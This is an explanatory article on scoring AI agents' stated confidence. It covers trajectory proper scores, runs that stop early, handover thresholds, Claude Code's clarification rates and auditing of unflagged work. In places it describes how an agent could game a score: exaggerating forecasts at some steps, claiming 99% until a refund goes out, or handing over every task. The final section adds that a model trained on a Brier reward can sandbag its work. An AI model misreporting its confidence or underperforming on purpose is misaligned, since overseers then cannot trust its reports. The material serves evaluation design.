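An agent that states its confidence at every step could warn of trouble before it pays a refund or cancels a booking. Similarly, a weather forecaster might put the chance that a storm hits a town at 30% on Monday, 60% on Tuesday and 10% on Wednesday, after the storm turns. All three forecasts are scored against the same outcome. To score an agent this way, evaluators must decide how to combine many forecasts of one outcome and what to do when the agent stops before there is an outcome.

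### A forecast of how the task will end

Raghu, Pandey and Pandey (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, define the forecast at each step as the probability that the task will succeed, given everything that has happened so far. In principle, one could measure the true probability by restarting the agent many times from the same point and counting the successes. This probability depends on what the agent does next, so the scorer must decide whether a success with human help counts. Below, success means success without help, and the chance that a task needs correction is one minus the forecast.

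An agent's forecast can rise or fall during a task, but if it reflects what the agent knows at each step, it has no predictable trend. If the agent knows that its next search will leave the chance of success at either 70% or 30%, with equal probability, then the chance is 50% now. If an agent's confidence falls on average over the course of its tasks, it was too high at the start or too low at the end.

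Asking an agent how likely each step is to be correct and multiplying the answers can give the wrong probability for the whole task, as Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) show in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*. Suppose a task has two steps, each with a 50% chance of success, and succeeds only if both do. Multiplying gives 25%. But if both steps rely on the same guess, they succeed or fail together, and the task has a 50% chance. If each step succeeds only when the other fails, the task cannot succeed. Multiplication also compounds overconfidence. In chains of four separate questions, Lin and colleagues found calibration errors of 0.16 to 0.20 for single answers and 0.36 to 0.53 for the products.

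*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) points out that long tasks often have many valid solutions, so several actions may be correct at the same step.

### The Trajectory Proper Score

Raghu and colleagues score every forecast in a run against the final outcome and add up the results. They call this the Trajectory Proper Score:

trajectory score = w₁ × S(F₁, Y) + w₂ × S(F₂, Y) + … + w_T × S(F_T, Y)

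F₁ to F_T are the stated probabilities of success at steps 1 to T, and Y is 1 if the task succeeded and 0 if it failed. S can be any strictly proper score, such as the Brier or logarithmic score. The weights w are positive and add up to 1. By default they favor early steps, where a warning is most useful:

w_t = 2(T − t + 1) / (T(T + 1))

Over four steps the weights are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Suppose an agent says 90%, 80%, 40% and 30%, and the task fails. The squared errors are 0.81, 0.64, 0.16 and 0.09, so the weighted Brier score is 0.56. Equal weights would give 0.43, because they penalize the slow start less. (Raghu and colleagues reverse the sign so that higher is better. The figures here keep lower as better.)

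An agent gets its best expected total score by reporting honestly at every step. To prove this, start with a single step, where an honest report gives the best expected score, as it does for a rain forecast. The expected total is the weighted sum of these expected scores, even though the steps share one outcome, because the expected value of a sum is always the sum of the expected values. Every weight is positive, so a dishonest forecast at any step makes the expected total worse, and nothing the agent reports at another step can make up for it.

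Raghu and colleagues state their theorem for runs of a fixed length, but an agent at step 1 does not know how long its run will be. Their proof requires weights that are fixed in advance, and the default weights depend on the run's length. Step 1 has a weight of 2/11 in a 10-step run and 2/31 in a 30-step run. Suppose successful runs take 10 steps and failed ones 30, and an agent at step 1 has a 50% chance of success. Its first forecast then counts almost three times as much if it succeeds, so it gets its best expected score by reporting 74%. A scorer can remove this incentive to overstate confidence by giving step 1 the same weight in every run.

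### What one number per run leaves out

Many evaluations reduce the confidences in a run to a single number, such as the last, the average or the lowest. The trajectory calibration error is the expected calibration error of those numbers across runs. Like the ordinary version, it does not measure resolution, so an agent that states its overall success rate every time scores a perfect 0.

Applying the Brier score to the single number brings resolution back, but an agent can then gain from misreporting along the way. Suppose the true chance is 50% at the first step and either 70% or 30% at the second:

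| Number kept | A dishonest report that does at least as well as an honest one |
|---|---|
| Last | Anything at the first step, then the truth |
| Average | 50%, then 90% instead of 70%, or 10% instead of 30% |
| Lowest | 100%, then the truth |

If the average is scored, exaggerating at the second step makes it equal to the true chance, while an honest agent's score is worse by 0.01 per run. If the lowest number is scored, an honest agent is still scored on 50% after its chance rises to 70%, which makes its score worse by 0.04. Scoring the last number does not penalize honesty, but an agent could claim 99% until the refund had gone out and admit its doubts only afterwards.

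### Good rankings with useless probabilities

To see whether the choice of score matters in practice, Raghu and colleagues collected runs from Gemma 4 31B, an open Google model. On Tau2-Bench, a successor to the τ-bench customer service test, the model succeeded in 44% of 201 runs but nearly always stated a confidence of 90%, 95% or 100%. They recalibrated these figures by fitting a curve to half the runs and applying it to the other half, which changed the three values to 33%, 34% and 47%.

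Recalibration hardly changed the ranking of the runs, with the AUROC falling by 0.010, or 0.3 standard errors. But the logarithmic version of the trajectory score improved by 5.67 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), or 43 standard errors. Much of that improvement depends on how the software treats certainty. It apparently counts a stated 100% as 99.9999%, so an agent that reports 100% throughout a failed run receives a penalty of 13.8 nats. If the software capped confidence at 99.9% instead, the improvement would be roughly half as large.

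The Brier version avoids this problem and allows a comparison across three tests:

| | Success rate | AUROC | Brier, as stated | Brier, recalibrated | Brier, always the success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA | 84% | 0.70 | 0.178 | 0.128 | 0.133 |
| HotpotQA | 58% | 0.56 | 0.356 | 0.242 | 0.243 |
| Tau2-Bench | 44% | 0.62 | 0.543 | 0.243 | 0.247 |

StrategyQA and HotpotQA are question-answering tests that require several steps of reasoning or search. Before recalibration, the stated confidences did worse on every test than a constant forecast of the overall success rate. After recalibration, they did slightly better than that forecast, with a skill of 4% on StrategyQA and less than 2% on the others.

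The difference matters once someone sets a threshold for handing over. If a failed customer service task costs as much as four escalations, the agent should hand over whenever its chance of success is below 75%. At that threshold, Gemma would almost never hand over using its original figures, but would always do so using the recalibrated ones. Since 56% of the tasks fail, always handing over costs less than half as much as relying on the original figures, but the agent still isn't choosing which tasks to hand over.

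### Runs that stop before the outcome is known

WebShop, a simulated online shop, cut off the agent after 30 steps. Of 500 runs, 163 finished, 145 reached the limit and 192 ended early because the agent's output was malformed. Raghu and colleagues excluded the malformed runs because such output is a sign of trouble. The runs that reached the limit, 47% of the remaining 308, had no recorded outcome. Scoring only the finished runs would leave them out, and they probably include the hardest tasks. Finished runs took 9.9 steps on average, a third as many as those that reached the limit, yet the agent's confidence was almost the same in both groups.

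Raghu and colleagues keep the unfinished runs by averaging over the two possible outcomes:

score of a forecast in an unfinished run = q × S(F, 1) + (1 − q) × S(F, 0)

Here q is the chance of success from the point where the run stopped. If there is no estimate of q, it is set to zero, which counts the run as a failure. On WebShop this improved the average logarithmic score from 0.816 to 0.657 nats, although the agent's forecasts did not change.

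They also checked the assumption on HotpotQA by resuming 87 runs that had reached a seven-step limit, each up to ten times. Two-thirds of the runs never succeeded, but 23% succeeded more than half the time, and the average chance of success was 24%. Counting them all as failures would be badly wrong for some runs. But if the event is defined as "success within the step limit", no outcome is missing, because every run that reaches the limit has failed. A team that always gives its agents the same limit could reasonably use that definition.

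Handovers are harder to deal with because the method assumes that runs end for reasons unrelated to their chance of success, such as a step limit fixed in advance. An agent that hands over a task stops because it expects to fail, and Raghu and colleagues say that their assumptions do not cover this case.

Leaving out the tasks an agent hands over can greatly distort its score, as agents B and C from the section on rain forecasts show. Both flag the same 80 of 1,000 tasks, but C exaggerates its probabilities, so its skill is −0.28 and B's is 0.19. If they hand over the flagged tasks and the scorer uses only the 920 they finish, B's Brier score is 0.0213 and C's is 0.0217, almost the same, because nearly all the evidence against C was in the 80 missing tasks.

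Counting every handover as a failure is worse still, because the 50 unnecessary handovers would then look justified. An agent could even get a perfect score by stating a 0% chance of success and handing over every task at the first step.

In a test, the simplest solution is to let every run finish. Lin and colleagues recommend switching off any rule that stops runs based on the forecasts being scored, or correcting for its effect. *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (2026) uses completed runs to simulate where a monitor would have stopped them, and counts stopping a successful run as a false alarm. The outcomes also have to be real. *EarlyEval* (2026) saves money by halting benchmark runs once a predictor is confident of success or failure, but it records the prediction as the outcome. Scoring an agent's confidence against those records would partly measure how well the agent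 agrees with the predictor.

A company with live customers could let a random sample of handed-over tasks continue in a copy of its systems. If it sampled 16 of the example agent's 80 flagged tasks, it might see six failures and ten successes. Counting each task five times would recover the original 30 hits and 50 false alarms. But with such a small sample, the estimate of 30 hits would have a standard error of about ten.

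### Confidence over as many as 50 steps

Lin and colleagues asked four models at every step for the chance that the whole task would succeed. They compared the answers with a baseline that knew only the step number. Qwen2.5-32B and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 300 HotpotQA questions in at most six steps. Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B did household tasks in ALFWorld, a text simulation, in at most 50:

| | Success rate | Early gap | Late gap | Brier score minus baseline's | Ranking compared with baseline |
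|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 66% | −0.10 | +0.29 | +0.02 | About equal |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72% | +0.25 | +0.61 | +0.05 | Better |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 51% | −0.12 | +0.42 | +0.13 | Worse |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32% | +0.30 | +0.83 | +0.51 | Worse |

Each gap is the average stated confidence minus the success rate among runs that reached that point. All four models were heavily overconfident late in their runs, though Gemini's late figure comes from only 13 forecasts. None had a better Brier score than a forecast based on the step number alone, and only Gemini clearly ranked its runs better than that forecast did.

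The step number predicts success well because successful runs tend to finish early. In ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B completed the easiest kind of task 97% of the time and took 16 steps on average. It completed the hardest kind 14% of the time and took 46 steps on average. An agent still working at step 45 will probably fail, but the models did not lower their confidence enough to reflect this.

Combining all the steps into one score hides the errors at individual steps. Qwen2.5-32B's forecasts were 17 points too low at step 1 and 32 points too high at step 6, but its overall calibration error was only 0.125. Recalibrating all its forecasts together cut that error to 0.028 but left the gaps at late steps almost unchanged. For Llama, recalibration brought the error below 0.001 by turning nearly every forecast into the same number. Like Agent A's forecasts, these were well calibrated but did not help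 find failures.

An AUROC calculated across all steps combined can also mislead. Llama scored 0.29, well below the 0.5 expected from guessing, partly because it grew more confident the longer it worked, while a growing share of the runs still going were bad. The baseline scored 0.77 because its confidence fell as runs went on. It gives every run the same forecast at any one step, so it cannot identify which runs at step 20 need help. Calculating AUROC separately at each step would test that ability.

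In *Last Step Matters* (2026), overconfidence shrank during long tasks, with average confidence falling from 77% halfway through to 65% at the end, against a success rate of 31%. This is compatible with the late overconfidence that Lin and colleagues found, because the two studies compared different points in a run. Every run has a midpoint and an end, so both averages in *Last Step Matters* cover the same runs. Lin and colleagues compared step numbers, and most of the successful runs had ended before the later steps. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) avoids this problem by following a fixed group of runs that all last at least ten turns. It also warns against using checkpoints such as "halfway" for live monitoring, because a run's length is unknown until it ends.

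A forecast can also score well just by recognizing hard tasks. *Continue or Restart?* (2026) analyzes 67,074 attempts by a coding agent at 6,306 tasks. About 80% of the variation in outcomes was between tasks rather than between attempts at the same task. Recognizing a hard task is still useful for deciding when to hand it to someone more capable, but it is a poor reason to restart the same agent.

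The ALFWorld runs also show how early a warning has to come. Lin and colleagues used a planning program to find the shortest remaining route to the goal, which let them identify the first step that left the agent further away. That step came about a third of the way through Qwen3.5-9B's runs and a fifth of the way through Llama's, and both models were about 85% confident in the action they were taking. They later reversed the setback in roughly 60% of these runs but still completed no more than 10% of the tasks, which Lin and colleagues attribute to the steps spent on recovery.

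### When to hand over

Even an accurate forecast leaves open whether to hand over now or wait for more evidence. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* treats this as an optimal-stopping problem, the kind of problem in which someone must choose the best moment to act while information is still arriving. A junior model can hand its task to a senior model at any of T steps. Let b be the chance that the junior will succeed and r the chance that the senior will. Handing over costs C, each further junior step costs k, and a wrong answer costs L. The expected costs from step t are:

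hand over now: C + (1 − r) × L

finish alone: (T − t) × k + (1 − b) × L

Handing over is cheaper if:

b < r − C/L + (T − t) × k/L

In the paper's example, the senior is right 90% of the time, and the penalties are 0.15 for handing over, 1 for a wrong answer, and 0.002 for each of 40 steps. The threshold is 0.90 − 0.15 = 0.75 at the last step and 0.75 + 39 × 0.002 = 0.828 at the first, because handing over at the first step also avoids the penalties for the remaining 39 steps.

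If the senior never failed and steps were free, the cost-loss rule from the section on Australian warnings would apply, and the junior should hand over when its chance of failure exceeded 15%. The senior's own failures raise this threshold to 25%. Unlike a reviewer who leaves good drafts alone, the senior takes over the task and may fail where the junior would have succeeded.

The formula assumes that the junior must hand over now or never. If it can wait, another step may settle the question for only 0.002. The paper finds the best policy by working backward from the last step, where the threshold is 0.75. At each earlier step, it compares the cost of handing over with the expected cost of taking one more step and choosing well afterwards. In a simulation with very informative signals, the best threshold stayed between 0.02 and 0.08 until the last step:

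| | Tasks handed over | Correct | Total cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior alone | 0% | 60% | 0.48 |
| Senior alone | 100% | 90% | 0.25 |
| Formula above | 68% | 93% | 0.20 |
| Best policy | 40% | 96% | 0.15 |

The formula did worse than the best policy because the junior started with a 60% chance of success, below the first threshold of 0.828. It therefore handed over most tasks at the first step, before learning anything about them. (The last two policies beat the senior partly because the simulated senior is no worse at hard tasks than at easy ones.)

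Waiting does little harm in this model because the junior is only writing an answer, but an agent with tools may do damage while it waits. The payment is in effect the refund agent's last step, so the low thresholds would apply while the agent looks up the order and the high one just before it pays.

### What inaccurate forecasts cost

The paper also limits how much money inaccurate forecasts can waste. Suppose the junior uses the formula's threshold but has an inaccurate estimate of b. The mistake changes the decision only if the estimate and the true chance fall on opposite sides of the threshold. The extra cost is then L times the distance from the true chance to the threshold, which is never more than L times the error in the estimate. Therefore:

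average extra cost ≤ L × average error in the estimated chance

average extra cost ≤ L × √(extra Brier score)

The extra Brier score is the junior's score minus that of the best forecast possible with the same information. Both limits hold only at the formula's threshold, where the two choices are equally good. The paper withdraws an earlier version that claimed the first limit held at any threshold.

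The limits can be loose. Suppose B's forecasts are the best possible, an error is as bad as ten escalations, and reviewers always correct what they receive. Agent A always forecasts a 5% chance of error, so it never escalates. Over 1,000 tasks, A's total loss is equivalent to 500 escalations and B's to 280, so A's avoidable loss is 220. The first limit on this avoidable loss is 520, and the second is about 960.

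The paper concludes from these limits that better calibration matters more than a smarter handover rule. But A is perfectly calibrated, and all of its extra loss comes from a lack of resolution. The conclusion holds only if "calibration" means closeness to the best possible forecast. The paper acknowledges that low calibration error does not guarantee safety, and it recommends the Brier score as the target.

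### A test on 257 programming tasks

The paper published three predictions before any tests on real models. It has since tested two of them on 257 short programming tasks, with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder model as the junior and a 7-billion-parameter one as the senior. The junior solved 62% of the tasks and the senior 81%. A statistical model estimated the chance that the junior would succeed, using the junior's average confidence in the words and symbols it had written so far.

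As predicted, these estimates separated successes from failures better as the answer grew. Their AUROC rose almost steadily, from 0.51 near the start to 0.76 at the end.

Another prediction was that handing over partway would give better results for the same cost than two established methods, choosing a model before work starts and checking the junior's confidence after it finishes. The paper lists this as confirmed, but it tested only the second comparison. To solve about 75% of the tasks, the models generated 30% fewer words and symbols when the junior could hand over partway. The saving in money would differ, since the larger model costs more to run.

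Handing over 37% of the tasks at random would have solved about 69%, so choosing which tasks to hand over added roughly six percentage points. The test also used a constant threshold instead of the policy found by working backward, so it did not measure what that policy adds.

The senior solved 96% of the tasks that the junior could do but only 56% of those that the junior failed, so a high chance of failure is not always a good reason to hand over. The formula uses a single figure for the senior and so overstates the benefit of handing over hard tasks. Lin and colleagues make the general point that one cannot tell from a forecast of failure how much an intervention would help.

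The third prediction was that the advantage over other methods would shrink as the forecasts became less accurate. This follows directly from the paper's main result, a limit on extra cost, but the paper does not test it on real models. The nearest evidence comes from the simulation, where accuracy fell from 95% to 86% when 30% of the junior's failures gave the same signals as successes. The junior also handed over fewer tasks, 37% instead of 47%, even though it needed more help.

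## Claude Code's questions to its users

Outside tests, agents seldom state how likely they are to fail. They usually signal doubt by asking the user a question. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses about 500,000 interactive sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to compare how often Claude stopped to ask for clarification with how often users interrupted it. The study is far larger than any of the tests described above, but it does not record which questions were necessary.

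### Two findings that sound alike

The study counts by turn, meaning the stretch of work between a user's message and the point where Claude stops. Claude itself rated the complexity of the users' goals. Two findings are easy to confuse:

- Claude asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones.
- Claude asks for clarification more often than users interrupt it.

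On the most complex tasks, Claude asks questions more than twice as often as users interrupt it, according to Anthropic's summary of the study, which Kostov reposted in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)*. *What Anthropic's Agent Autonomy Research Means for Your Content Operations* (2026), by the software company Cosmic, reports that on those tasks Claude asked in 16.4% of turns and users interrupted in 7.1%. If Cosmic's figures are right, Claude asked in fewer than 8.2% of turns on the simplest tasks, because it asks more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

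The first finding compares Claude with itself, while the second also depends on the users, whose habits change. People with about ten sessions interrupt in 5% of turns, and experienced users in about 9%. Anthropic explains that new users tend to approve each action before it runs, while experienced users let Claude work and step in when something goes wrong. The gap between questions and interruptions could therefore shrink as a company's staff gained experience, even if Claude didn't change.

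Anthropic says the first finding suggests that Claude has "some calibration about its own uncertainty", but warns against overstating this. It notes that Claude may not stop at the right moments or may ask unnecessary questions, and that product features such as Plan Mode may affect how often it asks. The warning matters more than the suggestion because nobody can check calibration without knowing how often Claude needed help.

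### Fewer questions in later data

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar et al., 2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from developers who had agreed to publish their logs. In the September 2026 version, Claude Code asked for clarification in 3.0% to 3.2% of turns, depending on how much of the code the agent wrote. Users interrupted in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns. They pushed back after about 46% of prompts by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting a failure.

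In these sessions, people interrupted Claude more often than it asked them questions. Baumann and colleagues call the low share of questions surprising given Anthropic's results. Some of the difference may come from the tasks, since the 16.4% applies only to the most complex ones. The developers were also early adopters working on public code, and the two teams may have counted different things as questions. Baumann and colleagues did not break down the question rate by complexity, so their data can't be used to test Anthropic's first finding.

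The product also changed during this period. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Willison, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on most plans. In auto mode, software decides whether an action may run, so a change in how often work stops may now reflect that setting rather than Claude's judgment.

Anthropic's later study, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), covers about 400,000 sessions up to April 2026 but gives no new figure for how often Claude asks questions. It estimates that users make about 70% of the decisions about what to do and only 20% of those about how to do it. Many users evidently expect Claude to settle the details without asking.

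### Which questions are forecasts of error

To find out why work stopped, Anthropic had Claude read 500,000 completed turns and 500,000 interruptions and group the reasons. The last column below sorts Claude's reasons for stopping by whether they signal a possible error:

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Signals a possible error? |
|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | No |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Usually not |
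| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | Yes |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% | No |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | Sometimes |

An agent without a password cannot continue, however sure it is of its plan. An agent that offers two approaches may expect both to work and want to know which the user prefers. An agent may ask for approval because it is unsure or merely because a rule requires it. Only the questions about vague requests, about an eighth of the total, clearly imply that continuing would probably go wrong.

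Interruptions need the same sorting. In 32% of them, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, which may mean Claude should have asked. In 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. In 14%, the user already had enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves. In 5%, the user changed the requirements, which Claude could hardly have foreseen.

If the same mix of reasons applied to the most complex tasks, Claude would have asked about a vague request in about 2.1% of turns, and users would have stepped in with context or corrections in about 2.3%. Claude's lead of more than two to one would have disappeared. These estimates are rough because the published categories don't cover every stop and the mix probably varies with complexity.

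### A good score from random flags

Asking more often on hard tasks is sensible, but it does not show that an agent can tell which hard tasks need help. Imagine an agent that can recognize a hard task and nothing else. It receives 1,000 easy tasks, of which 2% need help, and flags 5% of them at random. It also receives 1,000 hard tasks, of which 40% need help, and flags 60% of them at random:

| | Easy | Hard | Pooled |
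|---|---|---|---|
| Needed help | 20 | 400 | 420 |
| Hits | 1 | 240 | 241 |
| Misses | 19 | 160 | 179 |
| False alarms | 49 | 360 | 409 |
| Correct negatives | 931 | 240 | 1,171 |
| Hit rate | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| False detection rate | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.26 |
| Peirce | 0 | 0 | 0.31 |

The Peirce score is zero within each difficulty group, as it should be for random flags, but 0.31 in the pooled table. The pooled score is higher because the agent flagged hard tasks often and easy tasks rarely, and nearly all the tasks that needed help were hard, while most of those that didn't were easy.

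If flags are random within both groups, the pooled score is a product:

pooled Peirce = (share of needy tasks that are hard − share of sound tasks that are hard) × (flag rate on hard tasks − flag rate on easy tasks)

In this example, the pooled score is (400/420 − 600/1,580) × (0.60 − 0.05) = 0.573 × 0.55 = 0.31. The first factor depends only on the workload, so with the same workload but question rates of 16.4% and 8%, close to those in Anthropic's study, the score would be about 0.05. Even a score that small can come entirely from recognizing hard tasks.

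Mixed workloads inflate the area under the ROC curve, as they do the Brier skill score. An agent that said 2% for every easy task and 40% for every hard one would have an area of 0.79, which is typical of language models answering factual questions. But within either group, the agent could not tell the bad tasks from the good ones.

Recognizing hard tasks can still save money. If an uncorrected error costs as much as ten escalations, the random flags reduce the total cost from the equivalent of 4,200 escalations to 2,440. But an agent that cannot tell one hard task from another should escalate all of them, rather than 60%, because each has a 40% chance of needing help, well above the 10% threshold. Escalating every hard task and no easy ones would reduce the total to 1,200.

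### Two islands with unpredictable weather

Meteorologists call this effect false skill from a varying climatology. Hamill and Juras (2006), in *Measuring forecast skill*, illustrate it with a planet that has two small islands, one warmer than the other. Each island's weather varies randomly from day to day, and forecasters can do no better than draw a temperature at random from the local climate. The event to forecast is a temperature above zero.

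If the islands have the same climate, the forecasts score zero. The pooled scores rise as the climates become more different, although the forecasts still contain no information about any particular day. Suppose the average temperature is one standard deviation above zero on one island and one below zero on the other. The temperature then exceeds zero on 84% of days on the warm island and 16% on the cold one, and the pooled Gilbert score of the random forecasts is 0.30.

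Pooling can also give one place too much weight. In another example by Hamill and Juras, the forecasts are useless on one island, where the event occurs on 2% of days, and good on another, where it occurs on 26%. The islands' Gilbert scores are about 0 and 0.53, which average 0.27, but the pooled score is 0.50 because more than 98% of the hits come from the second island. If a company pools all its agent's work, the score likewise mostly reflects the tasks on which errors are common.

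The effect is large in real forecasts. Hamill and Juras scored 25 winters of forecasts of more than 5 mm of rain in a day across the contiguous United States. A single pooled table gave a Gilbert score of about 0.415. When they divided the locations into six groups by how often such rain fell and averaged the groups' scores, the result was about 0.28. Dividing the locations more finely changed little.

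### Scoring within groups

Filling in a separate four-cell table for each group of tasks with a similar base rate fixes this problem. If a company needs one number, it can average the groups' scores, weighted by the number of tasks in each. For the agent that flags tasks at random, the average is zero.

The scorer should define the groups using only what was known before the agent could ask. If a model rates complexity from the full transcript, it may rate a session as complex because the agent asked many questions, and the grouping then depends on the behavior being scored. The paired tasks in Ambig-DS avoid this problem.

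Hamill and Juras also recommend checking that a forecast without skill scores zero. For an agent, the scorer can randomly shuffle the flags among the tasks in each group and recalculate the pooled score. In the example, the score would stay near 0.31, which would show that none of the agent's original score came from judgment within the groups.

Smaller groups make the scores noisier. The 1,000 easy tasks include only 20 that need help, so a hit rate near one-half would have a standard error of 0.11. Hamill and Juras acknowledge that an average over small groups can be sensitive to outliers. It is probably better to start with a few broad groups, such as easy, medium and hard, than with 50 narrow ones.

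### Misses that nobody reports

A table for each group still requires the outcome of every task, but companies usually learn outcomes selectively. They may learn of a mistake in unflagged work only if a user notices and objects.

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,574 real coding sessions and identified 16,118 episodes in which a developer visibly corrected the agent or objected to its work. The logs don't show cases where developers quietly repaired the code themselves. The count therefore misses small bugs more often than ignored instructions, since developers are more likely to fix a small bug in the editor without complaining.

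Selection also biases the figures on how errors were resolved. In episodes with a logged resolution, the agent fixed the problem after pushback 91% of the time and corrected itself without pushback only 3% of the time. But Tang and colleagues counted an episode only if a developer objected at some point, which excluded errors the agent fixed before anyone complained. The 3% therefore greatly understates how often agents catch their own mistakes.

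Some serious errors also draw no interruption or complaint. Baumann and colleagues ran a security scanner on the code before and after each commit. It found 0.47 new vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines in sessions where agents wrote at least 99% of the code, compared with 0.15 in sessions where people and agents shared the writing. Users pushed back about equally often in both kinds of session. An interruption, like a step limit, can also stop the agent before the outcome is known.

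Unrecorded misses inflate the agent's hit rate, so an agent that people watch less closely appears better at knowing when to ask. If customers complain about only five of the 20 misses in the running example, the recorded hit rate is 30/35, or 0.86, instead of 0.60. If they complain about only one, it rises to 0.97.

Tornado records can have a similar gap. A tornado enters the record when somebody sees it or finds its damage, so one that crosses empty land at night may never count as a miss. Tornadoes with a warning are more likely to be recorded because the warning makes people look. Suppose forecasters warn of 60 out of 100 tornadoes, and the record includes 95% of those with a warning but only 70% of the others. The official table then has 57 hits and 28 misses, which gives a hit rate of 0.67 instead of 0.60.

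*Forecast verification* warns that pooled results overrepresent regions with many weather stations. Records of agents' work similarly overrepresent people who write down what happened. In its later study, Anthropic counts a success as verified only if there is firm evidence, which can include the user's explicit confirmation. Managers did slightly better than software engineers on this measure, and Anthropic suggests that managers may just be more likely to say that they got what they wanted.

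### What a review can and cannot establish

Reviewing the flagged cases also introduces bias. An employee who receives a question may assume that something is wrong and find something to change, which turns a false alarm into a hit. This bias is worst when the agent offers a choice between approaches, because any answer can look like a correction. The agent should therefore record what it would have done without a reply, so that a reviewer can judge whether that default was acceptable.

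Reviewers also overlook errors. Willison describes a test published by Anthropic in which 1,053 paid testers were each asked to approve one clearly dangerous action during a coding session. Only 13.6% refused. A reviewer's approval is therefore weak evidence that an action was safe, though an auditor with more time and fewer interruptions would probably do better.

Hiding the agent's flags from reviewers helps keep the hit rate accurate. Suppose reviewers recognize 80% of errors in flagged and unflagged work alike. In the running example, they would find 24 of the 30 hits and 16 of the 20 misses, and the hit rate would still be 0.60. If they knew about the flags and found every error in flagged work but only half of those in unflagged work, the hit rate would appear to be 30/40, or 0.75. Even with the flags hidden, reviewers who recognize 80% of errors would put the false alarm ratio at 0.70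 instead of 0.625. Adding some known errors to the review would show how many they overlook.

### Auditing the work that the agent did not flag

Suppose a company reviews a random sample of 100 of the running agent's 920 unflagged tasks. Each error in the sample then stands for 9.2 errors in the full set. The agent really missed 20, so the sample should contain about two, but chance can change that considerably:

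| Errors found in 100 tasks | Chance | Estimated misses | Estimated hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11% | 0 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 25% | 9 | 0.77 |
| 2 | 27% | 18 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 20% | 28 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 11% | 37 | 0.45 |
| 5 or more | 7% | 46 or more | 0.39 or less |

The chance of finding none is (1 − 20/920)¹⁰⁰, or about 11%. (It is closer to 10% if the reviewer draws 100 different tasks from exactly these 920.) A company that finds none should report a range for the error rate rather than announce that its agent catches every error. After 100 clean reviews, the Wilson interval, a standard method that works for shares near zero, allows for an error rate of up to 3.7%. At that upper limit, the agent would have 34 misses and a hit rate of 0.47.

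Even reviewing all 1,000 tasks leaves some uncertainty about the agent's future performance, because they contain only 50 errors. The standard error of the hit rate is √(0.60 × 0.40 / 50) = 0.07, so the 95% range is 0.60 plus or minus about 0.14. With 100 audited tasks the standard error is about 0.17, and with 300 it is about 0.10. An improvement from 0.60 to 0.65 would be too small to detect in any of these reviews.

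The company can use its reviewers' time better by sampling risky work more heavily. Suppose it sets aside 120 of the unflagged tasks because they involved large payments or unusual requests, and 14 of the 20 misses are among them. It reviews 40 of these and 60 of the 800 routine tasks:

| | Unflagged tasks | Reviewed | Weight of each | Misses present | Misses found, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
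| Risky | 120 | 40 | 3 | 14 | 4.7 |
| Routine | 800 | 60 | 13.3 | 6 | 0.5 |

A reviewed task's weight is the number of tasks it represents. If reviewers find five errors in the risky sample, where the weight is 3, and none in the routine one, they estimate 5 × 3 = 15 misses and a hit rate of 30/45, or 0.67. Without the weights, they would estimate 46 misses and a hit rate of 0.39 from the same five errors in 100 reviews.

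This design has less than a 0.2% chance of finding no misses, and it gives engineers more than twice as many examples to learn from. It improves the estimate of the number of misses less, lowering the standard error only from about 13 to 10, because a single error in the routine sample still adds 13 to the estimated total. The company also needs to keep some routine tasks in the sample, or it will never learn about errors in work that everyone considered safe.

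The same method could test whether Claude Code stops at the right moments. Anthropic says privacy constraints prevent it from inspecting the underlying sessions by hand, but researchers can read the public sessions in SWE-chat. Only about 30 of every 1,000 turns include a question, so a simple random sample would be inefficient. Auditors could instead draw 200 turns with a question and 200 without from each complexity group, leaving out questions about credentials or preferences.

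Suppose that, in one group where Claude asks in 3% of turns, reviewers judge that 120 of the 200 questions were needed and that Claude should have asked in ten of the 200 other turns. The raw counts give a hit rate of 120/130, or 0.92. But the turns without a question represent 97% of the work, so the weighted hit rate is:

(0.03 × 0.60) / (0.03 × 0.60 + 0.97 × 0.05) = 0.27

The uncertainty in those ten missed questions alone means the hit rate could be from about 0.17 to 0.40. To narrow that range, the auditors would need to read more of the turns in which Claude asked nothing.

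## Training a model on a scoring rule, and how a trained agent can cheat it

Most of the confidence levels in the previous sections came from models that nobody had trained to state them accurately. A developer can train a model to do this by using a proper score as the reward, because the model then gets the highest reward, on average, by stating its confidence honestly. The Brier score rewards a model for being honest about its chance of error, but the model can also change that chance by doing its work badly.

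### A reward for answers and confidence together

Developers usually use reinforcement learning to teach language models to reason. The model attempts many problems, receives a reward for each attempt, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned high rewards. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a wrong guess scores no lower than giving no answer. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) found that such training raised one model's average confidence on competition mathematics from about 88% to above 98%.

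Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract a Brier penalty from the usual reward:

reward = correct − (confidence − correct)²

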